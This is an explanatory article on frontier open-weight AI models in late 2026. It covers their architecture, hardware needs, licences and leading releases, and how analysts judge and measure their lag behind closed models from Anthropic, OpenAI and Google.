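# Open-weight AI models at the frontier and their standing as alternatives to closed systems

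## What an open-weight model is, and which ones lead in late 2026

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The best-known AI products, including Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT, use closed models, which stay on computers the developer controls and receive customers' requests there. During 2026 the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, came within a few months of the strongest closed ones on general benchmarks, and companies and governments began to treat them as real alternatives.

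### Weights, training and the API

A language model is a very large mathematical function. It takes text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks a likely one, adds it to the text and runs the function again, building the answer one token at a time. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, also called parameters, which are billions of numbers by which the model multiplies its input, layer after layer.

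Before training, the weights are random and the output is gibberish. Training software feeds the model text, compares the predicted next token with the real one, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction. After trillions of comparisons, the weights encode statistical relationships between words, factual associations and rules of thumb for reasoning, according to AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*. Developers then train the model further on conversations, coding and other tasks. The result is a set of files, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model.

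Fine-tuning means training a model further on new data to change what it does, for instance on a hospital's discharge letters so that it writes in the same format. It usually costs a tiny fraction of the original training. With a popular shortcut called LoRA, an engineer leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra numbers that adjust their effect. According to AI Central, this takes hours on a single high-end GPU (the kind of processor that does most AI computing). That can only be true for models small enough to fit on one GPU, and the largest open-weight models are too big.

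An API, or application programming interface, lets a customer's software send requests to a model running on someone else's computers and get answers back. The customer pays by the token.

### Closed, open-weight and open-source

Users can reach a closed model only through an app or an API. The weights stay on servers that the developer controls or trusts, and the developer decides the price, the usage limits and how long the model remains available. AI Central noted that when Anthropic retired two Claude models from its API in 2026, every application built on them had to switch models or stop working.

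A company that has downloaded an open-weight model does not face that problem. It can keep running the same version for as long as it likes, fine-tune it, and keep its own data inside its own network. It usually doesn't get the training data, or the code and methods that turned the data into weights. So it can't check what the model learned from, look for bias in the source material or judge the copyright exposure, and nobody outside the developer can reproduce the model from scratch. In AI Central's view, most companies accept this because they mainly want to run and adapt the model, but it is a constraint in healthcare, finance and defence, where regulators may want a full audit.

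A fully open-source model comes with the data and code as well as the weights. Examples include OLMo, from the American research institute AI2, and a Swiss national model that a public consortium trained on public supercomputers. Such models are rare, and none of the leading models of late 2026 is fully open-source. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), from Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, compares sixteen notable open releases with the Open Source Initiative's definition, which is the usual standard for the term. None of the sixteen came with the data recipe that the definition requires.

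News reports and companies still call nearly any downloadable model "open-source". Moonshot AI, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi models, is more careful. The programmer Willison noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026) that it consistently writes "open weight" in its own materials.

### From a download to a working model

The largest open-weight models use a design called mixture-of-experts. In an ordinary ("dense") model, every token passes through every weight. In a mixture-of-experts model, most layers contain many parallel blocks, the experts, and a small router. For each token the router computes a score for every expert. Only the few with the highest scores run, and the layer adds up their outputs in proportion to those scores. Leaving out some detail, a layer that runs 16 experts computes

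output = S(x) + g₁E₁(x) + g₂E₂(x) + … + g₁₆E₁₆(x)

where x is the list of numbers standing for the current token, E₁ to E₁₆ are the selected experts, the g's are the proportions from the router, and S is a shared part that runs for every token. The name "expert" is a little misleading, since nobody assigns the blocks their subjects. Whatever division of labour exists comes out of training.

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro builds on the company's July 2026 model, *Kimi K3*. The K3 model card lists 896 experts, of which 16 run for any given token, plus 2 shared experts. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which about 104 billion, or just under 4%, are active per token. Amazon's Ergo has a similar design but fewer experts, with 256 in each layer, 8 of them active, and 1 shared, according to Mint's *Amazon launches Ergo*.

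This saves a great deal of arithmetic, and therefore time and electricity, but it doesn't reduce the memory required. The next token may need any of the experts, so the machine has to keep all 2.8 trillion parameters quickly accessible even though it uses only 104 billion at each step. Anyone who plans for a 104-billion-parameter model will buy far too little memory.

The memory the weights take up depends on how precisely each one is stored. At 16 bits (two bytes) each, 2.8 trillion weights take up 5.6 terabytes. Developers can shrink this by quantization, which rounds the weights to fewer possible values. At 4 bits, each weight has only 16 possible values, scaled by a factor that a group of neighbouring weights shares, and the total falls to 1.4 terabytes. IT之家, a Chinese technology news site, gave both figures when Moonshot published the weights in November, and warned that a single machine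 with consumer graphics cards has essentially no chance of running the model, even though anyone can download it. Such cards have tens of gigabytes of memory each.

Rounding can reduce accuracy. To limit the loss, Moonshot rounded Kimi K3's weights to 4 bits during its later training, so that the model adapted to the coarser numbers. The K3 download is 1.56 terabytes, a bit more than it would be if every weight were stored at 4 bits, because parts of the model stay at 16 bits.

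K3 has the same parameter counts as the newer K3.1 Pro, so the hardware that runs K3 is a fair guide to what K3.1 Pro needs. According to *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the makers of vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, the easiest setup is a server with eight Nvidia B300 GPUs or eight AMD MI355X GPUs. Eight B300s have about 2.3 terabytes of memory in total. The weights fill two-thirds of that, and much of the rest holds intermediate results for the text the model is processing. Hyperstack, a company that rents out GPUs, got K3 running on older hardware, but it needed 32 Nvidia H100s, which together cost $64 an hour, or about $560,000 if left on all year. A cluster like this can serve many people at once, so the cost may be reasonable for a large company with steady demand, but it is too high for nearly everyone else.

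Smaller models need less hardware. Amazon published Ergo at three levels of precision, and Mint reported that the 4-bit version needs at least four GPUs, the 8-bit version eight and the 16-bit version sixteen. Meta says its Muse Spark Open runs on two linked Mac Studios, Apple's desktop workstations, with M5 Ultra chips, according to Anews' *Meta unveils new open AI model to rival Chinese competition* (2026). That is plausible judging by size alone, since the model's 816 billion parameters would take up roughly 410 gigabytes at 4 bits. An individual professional could own two such top-end workstations.

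Many users of the biggest open-weight models therefore never download them and instead pay for an API, as they would with a closed model. But companies other than the developer can also sell access to an open-weight model. On the day Moonshot released K3's weights, Willison found seven providers already offering the model through OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to whichever host the customer picks.

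### What the licences allow

People who have a model's files still need permission to use them, which comes from the licence. The simplest case among the leading models is DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which DeepSeek offers under the MIT licence, a short, standard software licence that lets anyone use, change and sell the material as long as they keep the copyright notice. An updated version of the model from October has the same licence.

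Moonshot wrote its own terms for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Anyone may use, modify, fine-tune and redistribute the model for free, with two conditions that Metro Libre summarised. A company that offers the model to others as a service and takes in more than $20 million a year must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. Any product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must show the name "Kimi K3.1-Pro" in its interface.

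The licence for K3 in July had the same two conditions. The first applies to "model as a service", which means giving outsiders access to run or fine-tune the model with meaningful control over the inputs, parameters or training data, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence*. Products that only build the model into a feature are exempt, as are businesses that only relay requests to someone else's servers. A cloud company renting out K3 by the token would therefore need a deal, but a bank running it for its own staff or a start-up selling a legal assistant built on it would not. The $20 million threshold covers the revenue of the company and its affiliates from all sources, and a company above it needs the agreement before it uses K3 for *any* commercial purpose. Graham and Xu, in *Kimi’s Tightrope*, called the threshold "comically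 low", since almost every cloud platform that resells models is already above it.

Amazon's terms for Ergo are similar. Its licence lets users run, fine-tune, modify and redistribute the model, including for commercial use, subject to an acceptable use policy, Business Standard reported. Companies that sell access to models as a service need a separate deal if their whole corporate group earns more than $20 million a year, according to IBTimes Australia's *Why Jeff Bezos Is Cheering as Amazon Gives Away Ergo*.

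Z.ai, the Chinese company behind GLM-5.3, sets a much higher revenue threshold and a different condition. Commercial use is free, and only organisations with more than $10 billion in annual revenue must go through a security review before offering the model as a service to others, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). In practice, this requirement applies to the largest cloud companies.

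Meta's licence for Muse Spark Open is probably the most restrictive of the group. *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026) goes through its terms. Products have to display "Built with Muse". Companies deploying the model need a separate licence if they make more than $20 million a month across their whole business. The acceptable use policy alone means the model isn't open-source in the strict sense, because the Open Source Initiative's definition forbids excluding any field of activity. All of these terms also apply to the model's outputs, so it is unclear whether anyone can safely use Muse-written text to train another model. The licence allows internal research and internal applications.

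The practical effect of these terms is uncertain. Lambert points out that almost nobody complies with display requirements of this kind, that Meta's licence is unproven in court, and that Meta will likely pursue only egregious violations. A large company's lawyers may be more cautious. The shift towards custom licences is fairly clear, though. In mid-2026 AI Central still described permissive licences, MIT or the similar Apache 2.0, as the default, and Z.ai had released the earlier GLM-5 under MIT. By December Moonshot, Z.ai, Amazon and Meta all had custom licences on their strongest open-weight models, and DeepSeek was the main exception.

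### The leading releases in early December 2026

The table runs from newest to oldest. "Weights out" is the day the files became available. For Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3, that was about two weeks after the developer first offered the model.

| Model | Developer (country) | Weights out, 2026 | Parameters: total / active | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ergo | Amazon (US) | 1 December | 1.1 trillion / 55 billion | Custom; large resellers need a deal |
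| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI (China) | 4 November | 2.8 trillion / 104 billion | Custom; large resellers need a deal |
| Muse Spark Open | Meta (US) | 15 October | 816 billion / 42 billion | Custom; large companies need a deal |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Xiaomi (China) | 21 September | – | – |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek (China) | 10 September | 552 billion / 8 billion reading, 16 billion writing | MIT |
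| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai (China) | 28 August | 744 billion / 40 billion | Custom; security review for the largest resellers |

V4.1 Flash has two active-parameter figures because DeepSeek (2026) took the unusual step of splitting the model into a part that reads the input and a part that writes the output. The reading part uses half as many parameters per token as the writing part. This design suits agents (models that plan and take many steps with tools) because they tend to read far more than they write.

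Xiaomi is unusual among these developers because it makes phones and electric cars. Its model was the top open-weight release on a widely followed index when it appeared, Franzen (2026) reported in *'Better than DeepSeek'*. The leading American models are very recent. Before mid-October, by Lambert's count, more than twenty Chinese open-weight models were better than the best Western one.

More open-weight models are planned. DeepSeek has said it will release a larger model, V4.1 Pro, and the French company Mistral announced Mistral Large 4 in October before its weights were available. Nvidia planned to release its next family of open-weight models after Ergo, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Enters the Open Model Race With Ergo*.

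Open-weight models are compared mostly with closed models from three American companies. Moonshot compared Kimi K3.1 Pro with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Amazon compared Ergo with several models, including Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Reports on Xiaomi's model also compared it with Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI. Meta makes both open-weight and closed models. Three days before Muse Spark Open, it unveiled two stronger closed models, Muse Wonder and Wonder Full.

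These comparisons go out of date quickly. In August, Z.ai compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and both had successors by the time Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights ten weeks later. The tests also compare slightly different things. Testers use a closed model as a complete service, including its safeguards. Moonshot reports in its notes on K3 that 35% of the tasks given to Claude Fable 5 on one long coding test triggered a fallback, which may have lowered its score. An open-weight model is released as weights alone, and whoever runs it decides what to add.

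## What it means to call an open-weight model a credible alternative

People who call open-weight models a credible alternative to closed ones may be making any of four claims:

- Equality: the model is as good as the best closed one.
- Replacement: it can take over a given task from a closed model.
- Fallback: it is good enough that closed vendors have to hold their prices down, even if few customers actually leave.
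- Secure supply: it gives a company or country AI that no vendor can withdraw.

These need different evidence, and a model can meet one while failing another.

### Telling the four claims apart

Equality is the most demanding claim, and it is hard to test because someone has to choose both the benchmarks and the closed model. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks when it announced Kimi K3 in July 2026. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) counted 30 wins for K3 against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, 19 against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 12 against Claude Fable 5. By that count K3 was slightly better than Sol, but Moonshot itself said in the announcement, quoted in Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's newsletter *Import AI 465*, that K3's overall performance still trailed both Sol and Fable 5. Counting wins ignores their margins and gives every benchmark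 equal weight.

People may not prefer to use the model with the higher benchmark scores. When the research firm SemiAnalysis ran its own agentic tests, K3 scored above Fable 5. But *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the firm still preferred Fable for its daily work, because Anthropic has built better products around its model and because benchmarks are an imperfect proxy for real work.

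Open-weight models often replace closed ones without matching the best of them. In early July the chief technology officer of DoorDash, the food delivery company, said it was giving "lower-level work" to Kimi K2.6, according to Fortune (2026). K2.6 was months behind the best closed models, but that doesn't matter for replacement as long as the model does the job reliably and costs less, including the cost of checking and correcting its work. According to Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*, the European bank Revolut went further and moved 2,000 engineers from Claude and OpenAI's Codex to Chinese open-weight models.

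The fallback claim is about bargaining power. Roughly, a customer stays with a closed model as long as

closed price ≤ open price + value of the closed model's better work + cost of switching

with everything measured per task. Suppose the open-weight model costs $0.94 per task, the customer values the closed model's better work at 40 cents, and switching works out at 10 cents a task. The closed vendor can then charge up to $1.44. If it knows this, it may keep its price below that level, and the open-weight model will have saved the customer money without doing any work.

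K3 cost an average of $0.94 per task in tests by Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, according to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*. Sol cost $1.04. K3 could do much of Sol's work, but its price was too close to Sol's to give OpenAI much reason to charge less. It would mostly have discouraged OpenAI from charging more. DeepSeek V4 was further behind in capability, but it cost $0.87 per million output tokens, against $15 for K3 and $50 for Fable 5 in Fortune's comparison. It could put much more pressure than K3 on prices for simple work, but almost none on prices for the hardest work.

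Reliable access to a model can matter even when the model is mediocre. In June 2026 the US government abruptly withdrew Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models (The Straits Times, *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3*, 2026), and customers who depended on them had no say. Mozilla gives the example of East African farmers who diagnose cassava disease from a photo of a leaf, using a model small enough to run on a phone with no signal. That model is far less capable than Fable, but no vendor can switch it off.

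Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reported that three days after launching K3, Moonshot ran short of computing capacity and stopped accepting new subscriptions. Whatever its scores, K3 was as dependent on one vendor as any closed model until Moonshot released the weights later that month.

A buyer who has a model's files still needs hardware and can't count on getting the next version. The licence can also leave the buyer dependent on the developer. Under its terms for the first three generations of Gemma models, Google may restrict use remotely, as Lambert (2026) told a Harvard class in *Open Language Models*. Moonshot's condition for large resellers likewise makes their supply of K3 less secure.

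### The argument for planning around open-weight models

Mozilla makes an optimistic version of the general case. In September 2026 it put the best open-weight model three points behind the closed leader on Artificial Analysis's index, at 60% of the price, and said that the gap resets with every release cycle. Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI* (2026) refers to 90% of the capabilities of an American model at a lower price, though it's unclear what 90% of a capability would be. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, sees a precedent in manufacturing, where it argues that China became a peer competitor to the United States by selling good enough products at very low prices.

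Written out, the argument goes something like this:

1. The lag is short. On 3 December, for instance, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier.
2. Most work does not need the last few months of progress.
3. Developers will continue to release strong open-weight models.
4. Therefore, buyers and governments should plan around these models.

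The claim about the lag would fail if open-weight models did much worse on new, private or very long tasks than on the public benchmarks that developers can prepare for. It would also fail if the lag grew steadily over several releases. Growth in a single quarter wouldn't be enough to disprove it, since the lag always grows between releases.

Measuring the gap in months also doesn't show how much capability a customer gives up, because that depends on how fast models are improving. If the best closed models gain two points a month on some index, a model four months behind is eight points behind. If progress doubles to four points a month, the same lag is worth sixteen points. Zvi Mowshowitz makes this point in *On Kimi K3* (2026), a review of the model and the reactions to it, where he writes that K3 was fewer months behind than earlier Chinese models, "but the months are denser now". Evidence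 of rapid acceleration could therefore undermine the argument even if every estimate of the lag were right.

Whether most work can do without the latest progress depends on whether "most" is measured by the number of requests or by their value. A company might send a model 100 requests a day, of which 95 are routine and worth 10 cents each, and five are hard and worth $20 each. An older model could handle the 95 routine requests, but they make up less than a tenth of the value. This premise would therefore fail if the valuable work kept moving to tasks that only the newest models can do. In *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, Lambert (2026) thinks something like this is happening. He thinks the best closed models keep unlocking more valuable tasks, while open-weight models make the older tasks far cheaper.

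Spending can mislead as evidence of whether a cheaper model is a credible alternative. If companies keep paying for the newest closed models after cheaper ones can do the same job, they may need the extra quality, or they may have long contracts and cautious managers. A better test would give a closed model and a cheaper one the same real tasks, without telling the reviewers which was which, and count the cost of fixing mistakes.

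The premise about future releases would fail if the leading developers kept their best models closed, withheld the weights until they were nearly obsolete, or ran out of money. Governments could also block releases. If one company withdrew while several others were still releasing comparable models, that would be weak evidence that the premise had failed. But a change in Chinese government policy could affect most of the leading developers at once.

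Even if the three premises are true, the conclusion is somewhat vague, because different planners rely on different premises. A company that wants to replace a closed model for one stable task needs the second premise but hardly needs the third, since it can keep the files it already has. A company counting on a fallback in its next contract negotiation needs all three. A country that wants a secure supply might accept a fairly long lag but would care a great deal whether releases continue. Lambert expects most countries to get their first foothold in "sovereign AI", meaning AI that a country controls itself, through open-weight models.

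Governments may also have to plan defensively for these models. If dangerous capabilities reach open-weight models a few months after closed ones, officials have to prepare for that whether or not businesses find the models useful. Only the first and third premises matter for this purpose.

### Expectations before Kimi K3

In 2023 and 2024, the usual view was that open models were about a year behind closed ones. The best-known open models were American, especially Meta's Llama series. SemiAnalysis later tested models from that period on four benchmarks then in use, covering grade-school maths, short programming exercises, trivia and multiple-choice questions. It set the best result on each benchmark to 100 and averaged the four. Llama 2, released in July 2023, scored 39.9, while OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7. Open models didn't reach that level until Llama 3.1 405B, released in July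 2024, which scored 86.

So a year's delay was a reasonable estimate, perhaps even a generous one. The gap later narrowed partly because OpenAI, as Cloutier and colleagues note, was mostly making GPT-4 cheaper and faster in this period rather than smarter. By December 2024 DeepSeek V3 had almost matched GPT-4o, scoring 94.1 against 95.5.

By then OpenAI had started a new race with o1, a "reasoning" model that works through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024, and DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, in January 2025. R1 was still 12.1 points short of OpenAI's model on SemiAnalysis's reasoning benchmarks. DeepSeek closed that gap with an update in May, eight and a half months after the preview. In March 2025, FAI described R1 as replicating o1 only a month after OpenAI unveiled it, seemingly at a fraction of the cost. The one-month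 figure is right if counted from the release of the full version of o1.

The public reaction was out of proportion to those numbers. Technology shares plunged, DeepSeek's app quickly became popular, and "DeepSeek moment" became the standard phrase for a Chinese release that shocks the industry. Mowshowitz attributes the reaction to a combination of factors. People compared the computing cost of one DeepSeek training run with the entire budgets of American labs. The app was free and displayed the model's reasoning, which was new to most users. DeepSeek also released R1 just before a series of American models, so the gap looked smaller than it did a couple of weeks later. Mowshowitz now puts R1 about eight months behind overall. He has the benefit of hindsight, but his estimate is close to SemiAnalysis's.

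In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2 in 2019, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. The company most associated with closed models evidently thought open-weight ones were worth offering too. The release did not bring the lead in open weights back to America. In the timeline of key releases that Lambert showed at Harvard, gpt-oss is the only model from outside China between December 2024 and August 2026.

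Because of this, people began to use "open versus closed" and "China versus America" almost interchangeably. The comparisons are different, since a Chinese company could catch up by building a closed model, and an American company could release the best open-weight one. Many headlines about Kimi K3 were about countries, so they are of little use to a buyer deciding whether to choose open weights.

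Not every later release caused as much excitement as R1. When Moonshot launched Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, a partner at the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures called it a "turning point in AI", and it ranked second on Artificial Analysis's index. Markets barely reacted, according to an article on Magzter. In February 2026 Lambert, an open-model developer and advocate, wrote that people claimed every four to six months that open models were closer than ever, and that they overstated it each time because the gap was holding steady at about six months. He was surprised that the gap wasn't growing, given how much more the American labs had to spend.

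Others expected the American lead to last at least a while longer. Gradient Flow wrote in April that the US advantage in coding agents was large and did not appear to be closing. A week before K3 came out, SemiAnalysis said that Chinese labs were "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier" (quoted in The Decoder). Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had not expected a Chinese model to approach the best American ones for at least another six months, and that Elon Musk had suggested it would happen in the first quarter of 2027.

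### The reception of Kimi K3

Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July 2026. The next day the news site Axios ran the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). The article's main evidence came from Arena, a service on which people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. Developers there preferred K3 to every leading American model for front-end coding, the building of the part of a website or app that users see. K3 also ranked above Opus 4.8 in Arena's broader text ranking.

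The article's headline was about equality, but its text made the weaker claim that K3 had caught up with models that defined the American frontier "just weeks ago". It also argued that K3 could upset the market without being the best model in the world, because many customers would prefer a model near the frontier that was 40% cheaper and that they could run themselves. These arguments support treating K3 as a replacement and as a fallback.

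Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, published a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI". He argued that K3 had overturned the conventional wisdom that China was six to eight months behind, and that the gap was now closer to "a matter of weeks" (Shen, 2026, *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*). By then Artificial Analysis had ranked K3 above Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and behind only Fable 5 and Sol.

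Some of the disagreement over whether the lag is weeks or months may come from when people start counting. People normally measure lag from the day a closed model first reached a given score, which must be earlier than the day a better model replaced it. K3 beat Opus 4.8, which had been Anthropic's flagship until Fable 5 replaced it in June, only weeks earlier. If Fedasiuk counted from that replacement, as Axios did, both understated the lag.

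An OpenAI employee known online as roon wrote that "the era of the chinese labs being far behind is over" and that K3 was at least on par with modern public frontier models. roon also predicted that people would find K3 somewhat less useful in practice than the first numbers suggested, a caveat that the more excited accounts tended to leave out. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said K3 seemed about as good in his coding sessions as the best public models from the first quarter of 2026.

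Fortune (2026) reported that K3's launch seemed to worsen a selloff in semiconductor shares that had already begun. It's hard to say how much of investors' unease was due to K3.

### The case against the parity headlines

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher at Cambridge, answered the Axios headline with "No it didn't", though he called K3 undoubtedly impressive. Mowshowitz, who quotes that reply, thinks such headlines come from a pattern in which a Chinese lab releases a model, someone cites an impressive benchmark, and commentators conclude that America's lead is gone. He lists ten occasions between R1 and K3 that could have set off another DeepSeek moment, eight of them new Chinese models from DeepSeek, Moonshot or Z.ai. He says many of the models were good, but none fundamentally changed the situation.

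An open-weight model's lag behind closed models depends partly on when it is measured. Suppose a lab releases an open-weight model every four months, and each is four months behind the best closed models on release day. The lag grows to eight months just before the next release and averages six. Commentators write most of their articles on release day, when the lag is smallest. A new model can therefore make the gap seem to be closing even when the average lag hasn't changed.

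The headline benchmark can also mislead. Arena measures which answers people prefer, and K3 was unusually strong at building attractive web pages, which is only one kind of work. Moonshot's published results come from K3's maximum effort setting, which typically uses many more tokens than Fable or Sol use in similar tests. Clark saw signs of "benchmaxxing", the industry's term for tuning a model for popular benchmarks at the expense of other abilities. Moonshot itself said that K3 trailed the best closed models, so the doubts about K3 do not rest only on Clark and Ball, who work for Moonshot's competitors and might be biased.

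Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who writes about AI, criticized people for drawing quick conclusions about K3 from nearly saturated benchmarks instead of trying it on very hard problems. When two models both score near 100% on a test, the test can't show which is better at harder work. Mollick called K3 a very good model, but about as good as he would have expected from the trend, unlike R1. He also suggested that the frontier had moved so fast that a model months behind it looked like the future to many people.

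The comparison with "public" models also left out Mythos Preview, a stronger model that Anthropic had announced on 7 April but not made generally available. Mowshowitz judged K3 to be solidly behind it, which by itself implied a gap of at least three months. He estimated that K3 was at least four months behind the closed frontier, and most likely six.

He cares about this mainly because of policy. He thinks this kind of reasoning has convinced many people in Washington several times, with substantial effects. People use the supposed loss of the lead to argue against any AI regulation, for selling China more chips, or for removing safeguards from American models. The day after K3's launch, David Sacks, an investor and White House technology adviser, warned that the US was in danger of losing the AI race and argued for a hands-off approach (Axios, *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case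 against AI regulation*, 2026). Other officials responded to K3 by reviving proposals to restrict Chinese models.

It is less clear that the headlines caused any of these positions, since Sacks was making his case before K3 and the officials had already considered restrictions. A mistaken belief in parity could still do damage by making such proposals seem more urgent and a few months' lead seem worthless. For example, if defenders can use those months to fix software before attackers have an equally capable model, a government that thinks the lead is already gone may waste them.

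### The reply from paid work

In August SemiAnalysis gave what is probably the best reply to the view that Kimi K3 was just another DeepSeek moment. Cloutier and colleagues conceded that DeepSeek's R1 had caused a great fuss, but said that "no one actually used R1 to do any economically valuable work". They said GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, in contrast, could do many of the coding and agentic tasks that had brought Anthropic's annualised revenue to more than $65 billion. They also noted that Fireworks, which hosts open-weight models, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day, about twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March.

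"No one" is surely an exaggeration, and the comparison has gaps. Token counts are a poor measure of how valuable the work is, and a figure for August is hard to compare with one for March. A model can also be capable of the tasks that customers pay Anthropic for without having taken those customers. Still, the basic contrast seems right. R1 mostly answered questions, while the 2026 models can work through long programming jobs, and companies such as DoorDash and Revolut have given real work to models of this kind.

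This reply supports the claim that open-weight models can replace closed ones, whereas Mowshowitz and Ó hÉigeartaigh were disputing the claim that the two are equal. It doesn't show that China erased the American lead, and SemiAnalysis doesn't claim otherwise. Mollick's point can also support planning around open-weight models. If K3 was where the trend predicted, the trend was holding, and the case for such planning requires only that the lag be short and fairly stable.

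Users who have a choice still disagree about how much the remaining gap is worth. Mowshowitz accepts that K3 is good enough for most people's agentic coding, but for a large share of his own use he would pay ten times as much for Sol or Fable as for the previous generation of closed models. Revolut's engineers switched to an open-weight model, and the company's coding costs fell by 90%.

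## How far open-weight models trail closed ones

An open-weight model's lag is the time since a closed model first did as well. For a model whose weights came out on date D, with a score of S,

lag = D − T(S)

where T(S) is the first date on which any closed model scored S or higher. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, applied this formula to every open-weight model that had beaten all earlier open-weight ones, which was 23 of the 324 on Artificial Analysis's list in June 2026. With today's date in place of D, the formula gives the current lag. That grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model.

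The formula gives the age of the closed model that an open-weight model has matched. It doesn't show how long open-weight developers will need to match today's best closed model, which nobody can know until one of them does it.

### How an index turns many tests into one score

S could be a score on a single benchmark, but most estimates use a capability index. The simplest kind is a weighted average. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1 of the best-known index, which combines nine tests in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. According to Raschka (2026), Mistral Large 4 scored 40.6, 18.9, 13.0 and 31.7 in these categories in early November. The average is about 26, which matches its published total.

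Average benchmark scores are a poor way to compare models over long periods. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, from the AI research institute Epoch AI, explains that a benchmark can only separate models that score well above 0% and well below 100%, and that models now pass through that range quickly. An index therefore needs new tests every few months, and an average over new tests isn't comparable with an average over old ones.

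Item response theory, a method from the design of school exams, gets around this by estimating how hard each test is. In its simplest form, the probability that model i solves task j is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

where θᵢ is the model's ability and δⱼ is the task's difficulty. If the two are equal, the model succeeds half the time. If ability is one unit higher, it succeeds 73% of the time. A program looks for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results together. Two models that never took the same test can still end up on one scale, as long as other models took tests in common with both.

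The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the Artificial Analysis Progress Index and the scale used by CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, are three of the indexes behind the estimates below, and they work in roughly the same way. On CAISI's scale, a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. CAISI gave DeepSeek V4 Pro 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

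On a chart of scores over time, the gap in points between two models is the vertical distance between them, and the lag is the horizontal distance. The size of a point is arbitrary, so an eight-point gap on one index may be larger or smaller than an eight-point gap on another. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures tasks by how long they take a human expert, and a model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of this time horizon. If that relation still holds, a model eight points ahead can handle tasks about three times as long.

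### A worked example from December 2026

Raschka's calculation uses the Progress Index, which Artificial Analysis designed to compare models released years apart. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337. The first closed model at that level was Claude Fable 5.1, released on 1 September. Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, so the lag at release was 64 days.

By 3 December no open-weight model had beaten K3.1 Pro, and the lag had grown to 93 days, although K3.1 Pro itself had not changed. Claude Fable 5.2 had since taken the lead among closed models with 368, but the lag would have been 93 days even if it had scored 500.

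The lag is only about 50 days if K3.1 Pro's release is dated to October, when Moonshot first offered it through its API. That figure is better for customers who only want to send requests to the model, but anyone who wanted to run or modify it had to wait for the weights. The choice of date also makes a small difference for Kimi K3. Raschka puts its lag at 95 days, measured to the release of the weights. Measured to the model's launch, the lag would be up to 11 days shorter, since Moonshot launched it on 16 July and planned to release the weights by 27 July, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

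Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model on 3 December, scored 323. Claude Fable 5 had reached that score 177 days earlier, so Ergo was almost twice as far behind as the leading Chinese open-weight model.

Ergo and K3.1 Pro differed by 14 points, or 84 days. A small difference in score can change the lag a lot because the closed frontier advances in steps, one model at a time. An open-weight model that narrowly beats one closed leader is matched with the next. If it scored slightly lower, it would be matched with the earlier leader, and its lag could be weeks longer.

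The lag can also be measured from a closed model's release to the day an open-weight model passes it, which can give a much longer figure. K3.1 Pro scored higher than Fable 5, which came out on 9 June. Unless another open-weight model had already passed Fable 5, open-weight developers took 148 days to do so. By the usual definition, the lag on the day they passed it was 64 days.

### The main estimates

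The table lists estimates of the lag in general capability, from oldest to newest. Epoch AI averaged the lag over long periods. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and later tested GLM-5.2 in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). Mozilla estimated the lag from METR's task lengths.

| Source | Date | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Average since January 2023, on the ECI | 3.5 months |
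| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, on CAISI's own choice of tests | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Average since January 2026, on the ECI | 4 months |
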